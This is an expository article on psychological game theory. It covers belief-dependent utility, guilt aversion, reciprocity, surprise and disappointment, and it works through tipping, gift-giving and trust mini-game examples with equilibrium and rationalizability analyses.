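# Psychological game theory: guilt aversion, reciprocity, esteem and other payoffs that depend on beliefs

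## What it means for a payoff to depend on beliefs

Psychological game theory is a branch of game theory for situations in which what a person gets out of an outcome depends on what people believe as well as on what they do. Ordinary game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. It assigns each player a number for each way an interaction can end, and assumes that each player tries to make their own number as large as possible. That works well enough for two firms setting prices, but badly for someone who hates to disappoint a friend, because the friend's disappointment depends on what the friend expected. An evening without visitors can be a letdown if the friend expected a visit and perfectly pleasant if not.

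John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, proposed a mathematical way to represent payoffs that depend on beliefs. Economists have since used and extended the idea to model guilt, reciprocity, anger, disappointment and the wish to look good to other people.

A game form is the rules of an interaction: who moves, what they can do, and the money or goods that each ending gives the players, called their material payoffs. Utility is what a player tries to maximise, and it differs from the material payoff unless the player cares only about money. A psychological game is a game form together with utilities that depend on the players' beliefs. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), a long survey of the field, uses "payoff" only for the material kind, so in its terms utility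 depends on beliefs, while the payoff does not.

A purely selfish player can also be in a psychological game. In *A Survey of Psychological Games*, Attanasi and Nagel (2008) classify a game as psychological if at least one player has belief-dependent motives, or if a player suspects another of having them.

### The right tip

Battigalli and Dufwenberg open with a traveller who takes a cab from a foreign airport and will never see the driver again. She has an amount M in her wallet and chooses a tip t. Her material payoff is M − t and the driver's is t. The driver makes no choice at all, but he does expect something, and the symbol τ (tau) stands for the tip he expects. The traveller feels guilty if she lets him down, and her utility is

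M − t − θ · max(τ − t, 0).

The last term is the shortfall, the amount by which the tip falls below the driver's expectation, or zero if the tip meets or exceeds it. The number θ (theta) is the tipper's guilt sensitivity, the weight she puts on another person's shortfall relative to her own money.

When her tip is below τ, adding a dollar costs her that dollar but shrinks the shortfall by one, which reduces her guilt by θ. If θ is above 1, each added dollar is worth it until the tip reaches τ. Beyond τ she has no guilt left to relieve, so her best tip is exactly τ. If θ is below 1, the guilt relieved is always worth less to her than the dollar, so she tips nothing.

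With 20 dollars in the wallet and θ equal to 2, her utility comes out as follows.

| Her tip | Driver expects 0 | Driver expects 4 | Driver expects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | **16** | 12 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | **14** |

The best tip in each column is in bold. A tip of 4 is too much in the first column, best in the second and too little in the third, though the driver receives the same money each time. Now suppose her utility depended only on the tip itself, perhaps because she enjoys giving or cares about the driver's income. She might still tip 4, but she would then tip 4 in every column, because her utility from each tip would be the same in all of them.

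Tipping habits alone do not settle which motive is at work. Customs differ between countries, so a traveller who dislikes breaking the local custom would also tip differently in different places, even without thinking about what the driver expects. To separate the motives, one has to vary what the driver expects while holding the custom fixed.

In the example, the driver's expectation is a first-order belief, a belief about what will be done. The traveller's guess about his expectation is a second-order belief, a belief about another player's first-order belief. Her utility depends on his first-order belief, but she cannot see it, so she has to decide using her second-order belief.

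Uncertainty about what the driver expects can change the traveller's tip. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect $4 or nothing. The first dollar reduces her guilt only if he expects $4, so it is worth θ/2 to her on average, and she tips only if θ is above 2. In general, she keeps adding dollars as long as θ, multiplied by the probability that the driver expects more than she is already giving, exceeds 1. The simple rule (if θ is above 1, tip what he expects) therefore applies only when she is sure what he expects. With θ at 1.5, she would tip $4 if she were certain he expected it, but nothing if she thought he was equally likely to expect $4 or nothing.

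The formula also treats every expectation as equally binding, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge is a simplification. If the wallet holds a lot of money and the driver expects all of it, the traveller might well find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

### Flowers or chocolates

The tipping example has a solution in which, once everybody knows what the tip will be, nobody wants to change anything. The best-known example from the 1989 paper has no such solution. A giver can send flowers or chocolates. The recipient likes both equally and has no move to make, but the giver enjoys surprising him.

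Suppose a giver sends either flowers or chocolates, and the recipient expects flowers with probability p. Her utility is the probability he assigned to the gift she did not send, so flowers are worth 1 − p to her and chocolates are worth p. She should therefore send chocolates if he thinks flowers are more likely, and flowers if he thinks chocolates are more likely.

In an equilibrium, roughly, each player does what is best given the beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. If she sends flowers for sure, he correctly expects them, so p is 1, flowers bring her nothing, and she would rather send chocolates. Sending chocolates for sure fails in the same way. She must therefore pick at random, choosing each gift with probability one half. If she favoured either gift even slightly, he would expect it slightly more, and she would want to send the other every time.

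An ordinary game can't produce the same result, whatever numbers we pick for the payoffs. With one active player and two outcomes, there are only two numbers to pick, one for flowers and one for chocolates. If one number is larger, she sends that gift every time. If they are equal, tossing a coin is a best choice, but so is sending flowers every time, because being predictable doesn't lower her payoff. In the story, being predictable takes away all her pleasure in the gift, so the game has no solution without randomising, whereas an ordinary one-player game always has one.

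Splitting the outcomes more finely, into "flowers, and he is surprised" and "flowers, and he is not", still leaves the giver's utility dependent on beliefs. Which of the two happens depends on what the recipient expected, and that depends, if he reasons correctly, on what she was going to do. Ordinary theory can handle the story if the recipient is given a move, for example if he is paid to announce an accurate forecast of the gift and the giver's utility depends on his announcement. But that is a different game form, with two active players and a forecasting task that the original story doesn't include.

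The same obstacle arises in games with more than one mover. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity includes a couple who each choose between opera and boxing and who earn money only if they choose the same. When both choose boxing, player 1 strictly prefers boxing. But the model has another equilibrium, a quarrel, in which player 1 chooses opera, player 2 chooses boxing, and player 1 strictly prefers opera. As Rabin pointed out, in a passage that Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote, payoffs that depend only on actions cannot produce both preferences, because player 2 chooses boxing each time. Player 1's preference changes because the players' beliefs about each other's intentions differ between the two equilibria.

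*Language-based Games* (2013) models surprise with a marriage proposal instead of a gift. Bob chooses whether to propose, Alice makes no choice, and Bob wants the proposal to surprise her. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) uses the same example to question the theory's usual assumption that Alice's expectation can be any probability between 0 and 1. People may distinguish only a few levels of belief, such as expecting a proposal or not expecting one. Ruffle's *Gift giving with emotions* builds a fuller model in which surprise, disappointment, embarrassment and pride all enter the payoffs. Depending on the beliefs and the cost of the gift, the model can have an equilibrium with a gift, one without, or only one in which the giver randomises. Every equilibrium leaves the giver worse off.

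A person who wants to surprise someone can also be worse off for having more options. In an ordinary decision problem with one person, an extra option can never hurt, since the person can ignore it. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, analyses an executioner who wants to surprise his prisoner as much as possible but cannot commit in advance to a random date. Because the executioner can change his mind, the prisoner's expectations change, and the executioner cannot surprise him at all.

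### The trust mini-game

Tipping and gift-giving each involve one active player, but most of the theory and much of the laboratory work concerns games with two. The smallest interesting example is the trust mini-game. The truster moves first and can either keep, which gives each player 5, or trust. If he trusts, the trustee chooses between sharing, which gives each player 10, and grabbing, which gives the truster 0 and the trustee 14.

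| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Truster keeps | 5 | 5 |
| Truster trusts, trustee shares | 10 | 10 |
| Truster trusts, trustee grabs | 0 | 14 |

Suppose both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other. If the trustee gets to move, he grabs, because 14 is more than 10. The truster foresees this and keeps, because 5 is more than 0. They end up with 5 each when they could have had 10 each. A truster who is unsure whether the trustee will share should trust only if he thinks the probability of sharing is above one half, since trusting earns him an expected 10 times that probability and keeping earns him 5 for certain.

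Many people in laboratory experiments do not behave like this. Attanasi and Nagel, who work through a version with smaller stakes, expect a fairly high share of pairs to end up trusting and sharing. They doubt that confusion explains it, because the game is simple and a trustee can easily see that 4 euros (in their version) is more than 2. That leaves motives other than money, several of which fit within ordinary game theory.

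An inequity-averse trustee dislikes unequal material payoffs. If he loses a fraction h of a unit of utility for each unit by which he is ahead, grabbing is worth 14 − 14h to him, because it puts him 14 ahead, and sharing is worth 10. He therefore shares if h is above 2/7. An altruistic trustee values each unit of the truster's money at a fraction a of his own. For him, sharing is worth 10 + 10a and grabbing is worth 14, so he shares if a is above 0.4. Neither calculation includes what the truster expected, so either trustee will do the same thing whether he sees proof that the truster was counting on the 10 or proof that the truster was resigned to getting 0.

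Other motives do depend on beliefs. A trustee who feels guilt cares how far the truster's payoff falls short of what the truster *expected*, so he has less reason to share with a truster who expected little. Reciprocity, the wish to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, requires the trustee to judge whether trusting was kind. The truster was only looking after himself if he felt sure of getting his 10, but he put his 5 at risk if he doubted it. Esteem depends on what the truster or an onlooker will conclude about the trustee's character, so it can matter who finds out. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), who extended the theory of reciprocity to games played in stages, classify altruism and inequity aversion as concerns about distribution. They also describe the "warm glow" of giving, or pleasure in the act itself, as neither distributional nor reciprocal. Warm glow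 does not depend on beliefs either.

The two families therefore make different predictions, at least in theory. Under inequity aversion, the trustee's choice does not depend on what he thinks the truster expects. In the experiments that Attanasi and Nagel review, however, trustees who think the truster expects sharing are more likely to share. This is evidence for motives such as guilt, but it is weaker than it looks, because a trustee who was going to share anyway may assume that everyone expects it of him, a tendency psychologists call false consensus.

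### From 1989 to the present

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler anticipated part of the idea in 1988 with their information-dependent games, but researchers date the field from the paper by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti a year later. Rabin's 1993 model was the first to work out what a single motive implies across a whole class of games. The motive was reciprocity, and the games were those in which players move at the same time.

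The 1989 framework let utility depend only on the beliefs that players hold before the game starts, which limited its usefulness in applications. In the trust mini-game, the trustee learns something by seeing that the other player trusted him, and a theory of kindness or guilt should be able to take that into account. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, rebuilt the framework to allow for beliefs that change during play, the beliefs of others, players' own plans and private information. Their survey, published in its final form in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2022, collects the motives that economists have since modelled this way. Applied theorists working on topics such as wage setting, voting and climate negotiations have mostly used reciprocity, while the follow-up work on guilt has been mainly experimental.

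## How games with belief-dependent utility are defined and solved

Defining utility over beliefs requires a way to represent those beliefs. In the trust mini-game, the truster has a first-order belief about what the trustee would do if she trusted him, represented by α (alpha), the probability she gives to his sharing. The trustee cannot see α, so he has a second-order belief about it, and β (beta) is his average guess. The truster may have a third-order belief about β, and so on without end. Game theorists call the whole list of a player's beliefs a belief hierarchy.

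A hierarchy is coherent if its levels do not contradict one another. Suppose the trustee thinks the truster is equally likely to be hopeful, in which case α is 0.9 and she trusts, or resigned, in which case α is 0.2 and she keeps. This second-order belief covers both her move and her expectation, so it implies the first-order belief that she will trust with probability one half. If he also put the chance of her trusting at 70 per cent, his hierarchy would be incoherent. The theory normally assumes that every player is coherent, is certain that the others are, is certain that they are certain of it, and so on.

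An infinite hierarchy of beliefs doesn't need another layer for beliefs about everybody's complete hierarchies. Battigalli and Dufwenberg, relying on earlier work by Battigalli and Siniscalchi, show that a coherent hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability judgement about what the others will do and what their complete hierarchies are.

In the 1989 version of a psychological game, utility is a function of both the ending and a belief hierarchy, instead of the ending alone. Games of incomplete information also contain beliefs about beliefs, but those beliefs concern facts fixed before play, such as an opponent's skill, and the modeller supplies them. In a psychological game the beliefs concern the players' choices, so solving the game means predicting both the beliefs and the choices, and the utility of an ending is unknown until that is done.

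### Best replies and correct beliefs

The 1989 paper's main solution is the psychological Nash equilibrium. It extends the Nash equilibrium of ordinary games, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) states the definition as two conditions on a pair (b, σ), where b gives each player's belief hierarchy and σ gives each player's strategy.

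1. The beliefs are correct. Every player is certain that the others will follow σ, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on up the hierarchy.
2. No player gains by switching strategy while the beliefs stay as they are. In symbols, u(b, σ) ≥ u(b, σ′) for each player's utility u and every σ′ that differs from σ only in that player's own strategy.

The same b appears on both sides of the inequality because a player who departs from the equilibrium does so unannounced, so the others' expectations don't change.

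In the Bravery Game, from the 1989 paper, Bob chooses whether to act boldly or timidly. Ann takes no action, but she expects him to be bold with probability q. His payoff is 2 − q if he acts boldly and 3(1 − q) if he acts timidly.

| Ann's q | Bold | Timid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | **3** |
| ½ | **1.5** | **1.5** |
| 1 | **1** | 0 |

If Ann is sure Bob will be bold, his best choice is to be bold, and the same holds for timidity, so both are equilibria. There is also a third, in which she thinks boldness and timidity equally likely and he is indifferent between them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg interpret the third equilibrium as uncertainty in Ann's mind, so Bob need not randomize. An ordinary one-person decision problem can't have several separate solutions like these. Bob gets 3 in the timid equilibrium and only 1 in the bold one, but he can't move from the bold one to the timid one by himself,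 because being timid gives him 0 as long as Ann expects him to be bold.

An equilibrium is sure to exist if the game has finitely many players and actions and if utility varies continuously with beliefs, so that a tiny change in what someone expects never makes utility jump. The marriage proposal game in *Language-based Games* lacks this continuity and has no equilibrium. Bob wants to propose only if Alice isn't certain that he will. If he is sure to propose, she is certain of it, and he would rather wait. If there is any chance that he won't, she isn't certain, and he would rather propose for sure. The flowers-or-chocolates game does have an equilibrium, because the giver's pleasure shrinks gradually as the recipient's expectation grows, and the giver is indifferent between the gifts when the recipient thinks they are equally likely. In games with several stages, theorists usually look for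 a sequential equilibrium, in which players also choose well at points that play never reaches. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that continuity is enough to guarantee that one exists.

### What the 1989 framework left out

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti acknowledged that it was restrictive to let utility depend only on a player's own initial beliefs, and the trust mini-game shows why. Suppose the trustee initially thinks the truster is equally likely to be hopeful or resigned, and his guilt sensitivity θ is 0.6. If he grabs, the truster gets nothing after expecting 10α, so grabbing is worth 14 − 0.6 × 10β to him on average, while sharing is worth 10. Before play begins, β is 0.55, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2, so grabbing is worth 10.7, and a utility function that uses only his initial beliefs predicts that he will grab. But he gets to choose only if she trusts him, and then he knows that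 she is hopeful. His β rises to 0.9, grabbing is worth only 8.6, and he shares.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg therefore replaced initial beliefs with conditional ones. Each player has a hierarchy of beliefs for every point the game can reach, and the rules of conditional probability connect these hierarchies wherever those rules apply.

A player's utility can also depend directly on other people's beliefs. Some motives require this, such as a doctor's concern for how anxious the patient will feel about a diagnosis. In other cases it is just simpler. As in the tipping formula, we can write the trustee's utility from grabbing as 14 − 10θα, where α is the truster's actual expectation, and use β only to work out what he should do. He makes the same choices whether we write his utility with α or β.

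A player's utility can also depend on other players' plans. Suppose that if the trustee shares, the truster can either keep her 10 or destroy it. If she plans to keep it, grabbing lets her down by 10α. If she plans to destroy it, she expects to end up with nothing, so grabbing doesn't let her down. She trusts and he grabs in both cases, so whether he has reason to feel guilty depends on her plan as well as on the moves played.

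In the 2009 framework, a player's strategy is both a plan and a true description of what the player would do. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) separates the two, so a player can plan one thing and do another. The trustee's calculation then depends on what he thinks the truster planned. If she planned to trust with probability q, she expected 5(1 − q) + 10qα at the outset. A trustee who is sure she planned to trust him takes her expectation to be 10α. If he thinks she planned to keep and trusted him by mistake, he takes her expectation to be 5, and so believes that grabbing lets her down by 5 whatever the value of α.

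The 2019 paper also makes time explicit, so a model can include anger that cools between periods. It lets utility depend only on first- and second-order beliefs, whereas the 2009 framework allowed beliefs of every order. Most applications don't need beliefs above the second order, and leaving them out makes the games much easier to solve.

### Rational plans and disappointment

People can also care about their own plans, because a plan shapes what they expect for themselves. Battigalli and Dufwenberg left this out of their main definition in 2009 and treated it as an extension. Their 2020 survey includes it in the general account, and its main example involves a single player and a chance event.

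A woman can take a sure amount x or make a bet that gives her an even chance of 2 or nothing. She dislikes disappointment, so her utility is the money she gets minus θ for each unit by which it falls short of what she expected. She expected x if she planned to take the sure amount, and 1, the average of 2 and 0, if she planned to bet. Suppose θ is 2 and x is 0.6. If she planned to take the sure amount, her expected utility is 0.6 from taking it and 0.4 from betting. If she planned to bet, her expected utility is −0.2 from taking the sure amount and 0 from betting.

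| Her plan | Takes 0.6 | Bets |
|---|---|---|
| To take 0.6 (expects 0.6) | **0.6** | 0.4 |
| To bet (expects 1) | −0.2 | **0** |

In the top row, betting gives her 1 on average, but half the time she gets nothing. She is then 0.6 short of what she expected, and this possible disappointment lowers her expected utility by 0.6. In the bottom row, the sure 0.6 disappoints her because it is 0.4 less than the 1 she expected.

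In this theory, a plan is rational if carrying it out is the best choice for someone who expects to carry it out. Mathematicians call such a plan a fixed point, because the best choice given that expectation is the plan itself. Both plans in this example are rational, and she would lose 0.2 by abandoning either one. When payoffs don't depend on a player's own plan, two different plans can both be best only if the player is indifferent between them.

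Taking the sure amount is rational if x is at least 2/(2 + θ), and betting is rational if x is at most (2 + θ)/(2 + 2θ). When θ is 2, both plans are rational for any x from 0.50 to 0.67. When θ is 0, both limits equal 1, so she bets if x is below 1 and takes the money if it is above, as in the ordinary case. If θ is 2 and x is 0.6, planning to take the sure amount gives her a utility of 0.6, while planning to bet gives her 0. Betting still satisfies the definition, because a person who already expects to bet does best by betting.

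There can also be no rational plan if she must be certain what she will do. Suppose she doesn't mind the first 0.5 of any shortfall, x is 0.5, and θ is 4. If she plans to take the 0.5, losing the bet won't disappoint her, so betting is worth 1 and she would rather bet. If she plans to bet, she expects 1, the risk of disappointment reduces the value of betting to 0, and she would rather take the 0.5. As in the flowers-or-chocolates problem, expecting either choice makes the other one better, but here the expectations are about her own behavior. The solution is also the same. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, both choices are worth 0.5 and either is consistent with her expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concluded in 2009, from a different example, that the theory must allow people to be unsure of their own future choices.

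When a player's utility depends on her own plans, she may also want a plan she cannot keep. In another of their games, Ann can stay out and get nothing, or trust Bob with a surplus of 4. Bob can grab 3, leaving her 1, or let her divide the money. She can then split it equally or give him 3 and keep 1. If she planned to give him 3, she would expect exactly 1 whatever he did, so she could never be disappointed. But she knows in advance that she would prefer the equal split if he let her divide the money, so she has to expect more than 1 and risk disappointment. If she thinks he is equally likely to grab or not, and θ is 10, trusting him is worth −1 to her, so she stays out.

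### What players learn after the last move

Theorists don't usually specify what players know at the end of an ordinary game, because it doesn't affect anyone's utility and comes too late to affect their choices. In a psychological game, utility can depend on beliefs at the end, so a player's choices may depend on what they expect others to find out.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate this with a special case of Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity. People's favourite clothing colours are spread evenly over a brightness scale from 0 to 2, and each person picks a colour to wear. A person's payoff falls by the square of the distance between the colour they wear and their favourite. It also falls by the square of the distance between what onlookers believe their favourite to be and 1, the fashionable taste.

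Suppose someone's favourite is 1.8. If onlookers see only the clothes, there is an equilibrium in which everybody wears 1 and anyone who doesn't is taken for an extremist, with a favourite of 0 or 2. This person loses 0.64 (0.8 squared) in comfort by wearing 1. Wearing 1.8 involves no loss of comfort but a loss of 1 in reputation, so 1 is the better choice. If onlookers instead learn everyone's true favourite afterwards, the reputational loss is 0.64 whatever the person wears, and the best choice is 1.8. The options, the tastes and the information available at the moment of choosing are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the onlookers know at the end.

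A complete description of a psychological game must therefore include what each player knows when the game ends, including players who never move. Tadelis showed in a trust game experiment that this information affects behavior. It also matters in laboratory games where people report a die roll for money, since they may report differently if someone else will see the roll.

### Reasoning without correct beliefs

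Equilibrium requires players' beliefs about one another's beliefs to be correct, which is a demanding assumption when people meet only once. Experience may not help much either, because repeated play reveals what others do more readily than what they expected. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also criticize sequential equilibrium, including their own 2009 version, because players in it never change their minds about what others believe and explain any surprising move as a mistake. If Bob starts out thinking that Ann means him harm and she does something unexpectedly generous, he still thinks she meant him harm.

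The main alternative is rationalizability, which identifies what can happen if players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on. One starts with every possible combination of choices and beliefs, eliminates those in which somebody's choice is not the best reply to any belief they could hold, and repeats the procedure with what is left. An ordinary game requires eliminating only strategies, but a psychological game requires eliminating choices and beliefs together, because beliefs affect utilities. If utilities are continuous, at least one combination always survives.

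Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna (2020), in *Epistemic game theory without types structures*, work out a version for games with several stages. They call a player rational if she has coherent beliefs, plans best replies to them, and carries out her plan. They also assume that players keep believing in each other's rationality for as long as the moves they see allow it. In a trust game, a guilt-averse trustee can therefore infer something about the truster's expectations from her decision to trust him. If everyone knows that his guilt sensitivity is high, the procedure leaves only trusting and sharing. If everyone knows that it is low, the truster keeps her money. If they know only that it lies in a range that includes intermediate values, the procedure rules out no way of playing the game.

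That last result seems the most relevant in practice, since strangers rarely know how prone to guilt the other person is. Almost all ordinary games have at least one equilibrium outcome consistent with what players infer from each other's moves, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg construct a psychological game that has none.

In 2019, Battigalli and colleagues recommended self-confirming equilibrium for people who play the same game many times, and they consider it the appropriate concept for explaining stable patterns in data. In such an equilibrium, experience never contradicts anyone's beliefs, though some of the beliefs may be false. For example, a truster who is wrongly convinced that trustees grab will never trust them, so she will never find out that she is wrong.

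### Could an ordinary game do the same job?

One objection to psychological game theory is that we could rewrite its games as ordinary ones by turning beliefs into moves, as with the recipient who is paid to forecast his gift. The same method handles information at the end of play. If the onlookers get a final, fictitious move in which they state their opinion of each person, then what they know at that point matters as it would at any other move. Kolpin used a related approach in 1992, with a version of the 1989 games in which players choose their beliefs.

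If we fix everyone's beliefs in a psychological game, the utilities become plain numbers and an ordinary game remains. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that, when utility depends only on endings and beliefs, a sequential equilibrium is a set of correct beliefs together with an equilibrium of the ordinary game that those beliefs produce. But we can't write down that ordinary game in advance, because the beliefs are part of the solution.

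Other economists have modelled reciprocity with ordinary games of incomplete information, in which people differ in type and judge each other's types from their behaviour. Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that these models can reproduce some of the same behaviour, but not all of it, because changing only what inactive players learn never changes the prediction of an ordinary game.

The fictitious move gets around this, but it changes the game form. It also breaks down when people care about their own expectations. If the woman facing the bet could choose her forecast, she would forecast nothing, and betting would then be worth 1 to her instead of 0. To prevent this, we would have to invent a separate forecaster inside her head who cares only about accuracy, which is a roundabout way of writing down the psychological game. For a motive like guilt, where one player cares about another's expectation,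 choosing between the two methods is mostly a matter of convenience, at least in equilibrium. For disappointment, the psychological game is a more natural description.

### Coarse beliefs and automated verification

*Language-based Games*, by Adam Bjorndahl, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, changes the formalism in a different way, by defining utility on "situations". A situation is a complete and consistent list of statements in some chosen language, and a player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference. A language that describes only actions gives an ordinary game, and one that also describes players' beliefs gives a psychological game. If the language cannot express fine degrees of belief, the players' beliefs are coarse.

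The approach also applies to preferences that don't depend on beliefs. For example, shoppers who would drive across town to save $50 on a $300 suitcase, but not on a $20,000 car, may be describing prices in a language that groups large prices into wider ranges.

Coarseness can leave a game without an equilibrium, as in the marriage proposal. But Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass prove that at least one rationalizable strategy still exists whenever each player's utility depends on a finite list of statements. With an infinite list, there may be none. For example, if Bob refuses to propose when Alice suspects a proposal, or suspects that he thinks she suspects one, or so on at any depth, then neither proposing nor waiting is rationalizable.

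Kwiatkowska and colleagues kept the 1989 definition and extended PRISM-games to solve psychological games. PRISM-games is a program that checks the properties of systems in which several agents interact under uncertainty. For single-stage games, their method goes through every combination of the sets of actions that players might use with positive probability, and looks for the equilibrium with the highest total utility in each combination. Two players with three actions each have 49 such combinations, and two players with ten actions each have more than a million, so the method is practical only for small games. Psychological utilities make the search harder. In one of their examples, the only player with a choice is indifferent between two actions, but the other player's utility is highest when the first action is chosen with probability 0.45. In an ordinary game with one active player,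 checking each action separately would be enough.

In one case study, a pedestrian decides whether to cross in front of a car that has right of way. The pedestrian's fear of a penalty for jaywalking grows with the probability of crossing, multiplied by a constant μ. When μ is 2, in one equilibrium the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car slows down three times out of four, so accidents can happen. When μ is 5, the only equilibrium is for the pedestrian to wait and the car to keep its speed.

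The software can also handle games with several stages, but only if each player's utility at a given stage depends on beliefs about the actions taken at that same stage. This rules out the trust mini-game with guilt, where the trustee's utility depends on what the truster expected before she moved. Two well-known examples of reciprocity, in which one player responds to the other's proposal, had to be rewritten as games where both players move at once. The largest reported version of the pedestrian game has ten rounds and 506 states, and took about a minute to solve.

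## Guilt aversion: the cost of letting someone down

In 1994 the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued that people typically feel guilt because they have caused "harm, loss, or distress" to someone they have a relationship with, and that people who feel guilty about hurting their partners or failing to live up to their expectations will change their behaviour to avoid the feeling. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) turned the part about expectations into a formula that works for any game form with money payoffs.

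In their model, one player lets another down if, because of what he does, she gets less money than she expected before play started. They call the resulting motive simple guilt, and a player who has it maximises

own payoff − θ · (what the other expected − what the other got),

where the bracket counts as zero if she got at least what she expected. This is the tipping formula again, now for games with any number of moves. If his choice affects several people, there is a separate θ for each of them, so he may mind disappointing his sister more than disappointing a stranger. The full version of the formula subtracts only the part of the shortfall that he could have prevented, because it makes little sense to feel guilty about bad luck or about what somebody else did. Leaving out this refinement never changes his choice, since he can do nothing about the rest of the shortfall anyway.

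The formula leaves out much of what the psychologists described. It doesn't require a relationship, and it counts harm only if the victim didn't expect it. In the formula, a trustee feels no guilt if he grabs from a truster who was certain he would, even though he leaves her with nothing.

Wanting to spare people disappointment also differs from wanting them to do well. Suppose Ann chooses between two options for Bob and has no money at stake herself. The safe option gives him 5. The risky option gives him 12 or nothing with equal chances, which is 6 on average. If Bob expects her to take the risk, he expects 6. The risky option would then let him down by 6 half the time, or 3 on average, while the safe option would let him down by only 1. Ann therefore prefers the safe option for any θ above zero, so the risky option can't be an equilibrium, even though it gives Bob more on average.

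### When the trustee shares

In the trust mini-game, sharing is worth 10 to the trustee and grabbing 14 − 10θα, where α is the probability the truster assigns to the trustee sharing. The trustee therefore shares if 10θα > 4, or equivalently if α > 0.4/θ.

| Trustee's θ | He shares if α is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | (never) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 |

In practice he compares these numbers with β, his average guess about α. If θ is below 0.4, he grabs even from a truster who was certain of getting her 10, because his guilt at letting her down is less than the 4 he gains.

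If θ is above 0.4, his choice depends on beliefs, and the game has more than one equilibrium. Take θ = 0.6. If both players expect him to share, grabbing is worth only 8 to him, so he shares and she is right to trust him. If both expect him to grab, she expects nothing from trusting, grabbing is worth the full 14, and she is right to keep her money. In a third equilibrium, she thinks the chance of sharing is two thirds. He is then indifferent, and she trusts him because two thirds is more than one half. Predicting what they will do therefore requires knowing what they expect of each other, as well as the rules, the stakes and θ. Anything that he knows has raised her expectations makes sharing more likely, which is how a promise could work. Reciprocity implies the opposite, because trusting him is less kind when she is confident of getting her 10.

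### What the trustee can infer from her trust

When the trustee chooses, he knows that the truster turned down a sure 5. If she cares only about money, she must have expected at least 5 from trusting him, so her α is at least one half. A trustee who reasons this way concludes that grabbing would let her down by at least 5. Grabbing is worth at most 14 − 5θ to him, which is less than 10 if θ is above 0.8.

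So if his θ is above 0.8, he shares, whatever else he believes about her. If the truster knows his θ and foresees this reasoning, she trusts him, and the equilibrium in which both expect him to grab no longer looks credible. If his θ is between 0.4 and 0.8, he can infer that she was fairly hopeful, but that isn't enough to determine what he does. Dufwenberg called this reasoning "psychological forward induction" in a 2002 paper that modelled investment in a marriage as a trust game.

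The inference gets stronger as the truster gives up more. If keeping gave each player 7 instead of 5, she would trust only if she expected at least 7, and the trustee would share whenever θ was above 4/7, or about 0.57.

A trustee could resist the argument by believing that the truster meant to keep, trusted by mistake, and never expected anything from him. In the 2007 model, this belief lets him grab without guilt, so an equilibrium without trust exists however large θ is. In the 2019 version of the theory, guilt still deters him from grabbing if θ is above 0.8, because a truster who meant to keep was expecting her 5.

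Trustees often don't draw the inference. In Gary Charness and Dufwenberg's 2006 trust experiment, trustees guessed how likely sharing had seemed to the trusters who trusted. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni re-examined those guesses in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (2015). When keeping paid 5 and the players couldn't send messages, only 19 of 45 trustees guessed above one half. When keeping paid 7, only 15 of 48 guessed above 0.7. Perhaps most people don't think this far ahead in a short experiment. They may also doubt that trusters care only about money. A truster who enjoys a gamble, or likes to see more money paid out in total, might trust with an α well below one half.

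### Blame

Simple guilt doesn't depend on whether the truster finds out what the trustee did. Under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's second concept, guilt-from-blame, her finding out matters because the trustee cares how much she blames him. Her blame is her estimate, once the game is over, of how far he expected at the start of play to let her down through his own choice. He loses θ times that amount of utility.

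Simple guilt and guilt-from-blame often lead to the same behaviour, and they always do in games with two players who move at the same time and no element of chance. They can lead to different behaviour when the victim is unsure whom to blame. In an example from the 2007 paper, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. A lone thief gets both dollars, and if both steal they get one each. Suppose they each have a θ of 1.5 toward Cleo, and she expects neither to steal. Under simple guilt, neither steals, because a lone thief gains 2 and feels guilt worth 3. Under guilt-from-blame, Cleo doesn't know who took her money, so at least one of the two gets no more than half of her suspicion. That person's guilt is at most 1.5, so stealing pays.

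Bad luck can also hide a selfish choice in the trust mini-game. In the noisy version that Charness and Dufwenberg used, a trustee who shares gets 10, while the truster gets 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. If he grabs, he gets 14 and she gets nothing, as before. She learns only her own payoff, so if she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he grabbed or she was unlucky.

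Suppose she is certain that he will share, and he knows it. If he feels simple guilt, he expects that in five cases out of six grabbing will take away money she would otherwise have had and leave her 10 short of what she expected. His expected guilt is about 8.3θ, so he shares if θ is above 0.48. If he feels guilt-from-blame, he expects her to get nothing, conclude that she was unlucky, and not blame him, so he grabs no matter how large θ is.

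If she doubts that he will share, he is less able to hide behind bad luck. If she puts the chance of sharing at 70 per cent and gets nothing, she should conclude that there is about a 72 per cent chance that he grabbed. She then blames him, and a large enough θ can make him share. But under guilt-from-blame the noisy game has no equilibrium in which the trustee is certain to share, because if she were certain of it, she would attribute getting nothing to bad luck, and he could grab without being blamed.

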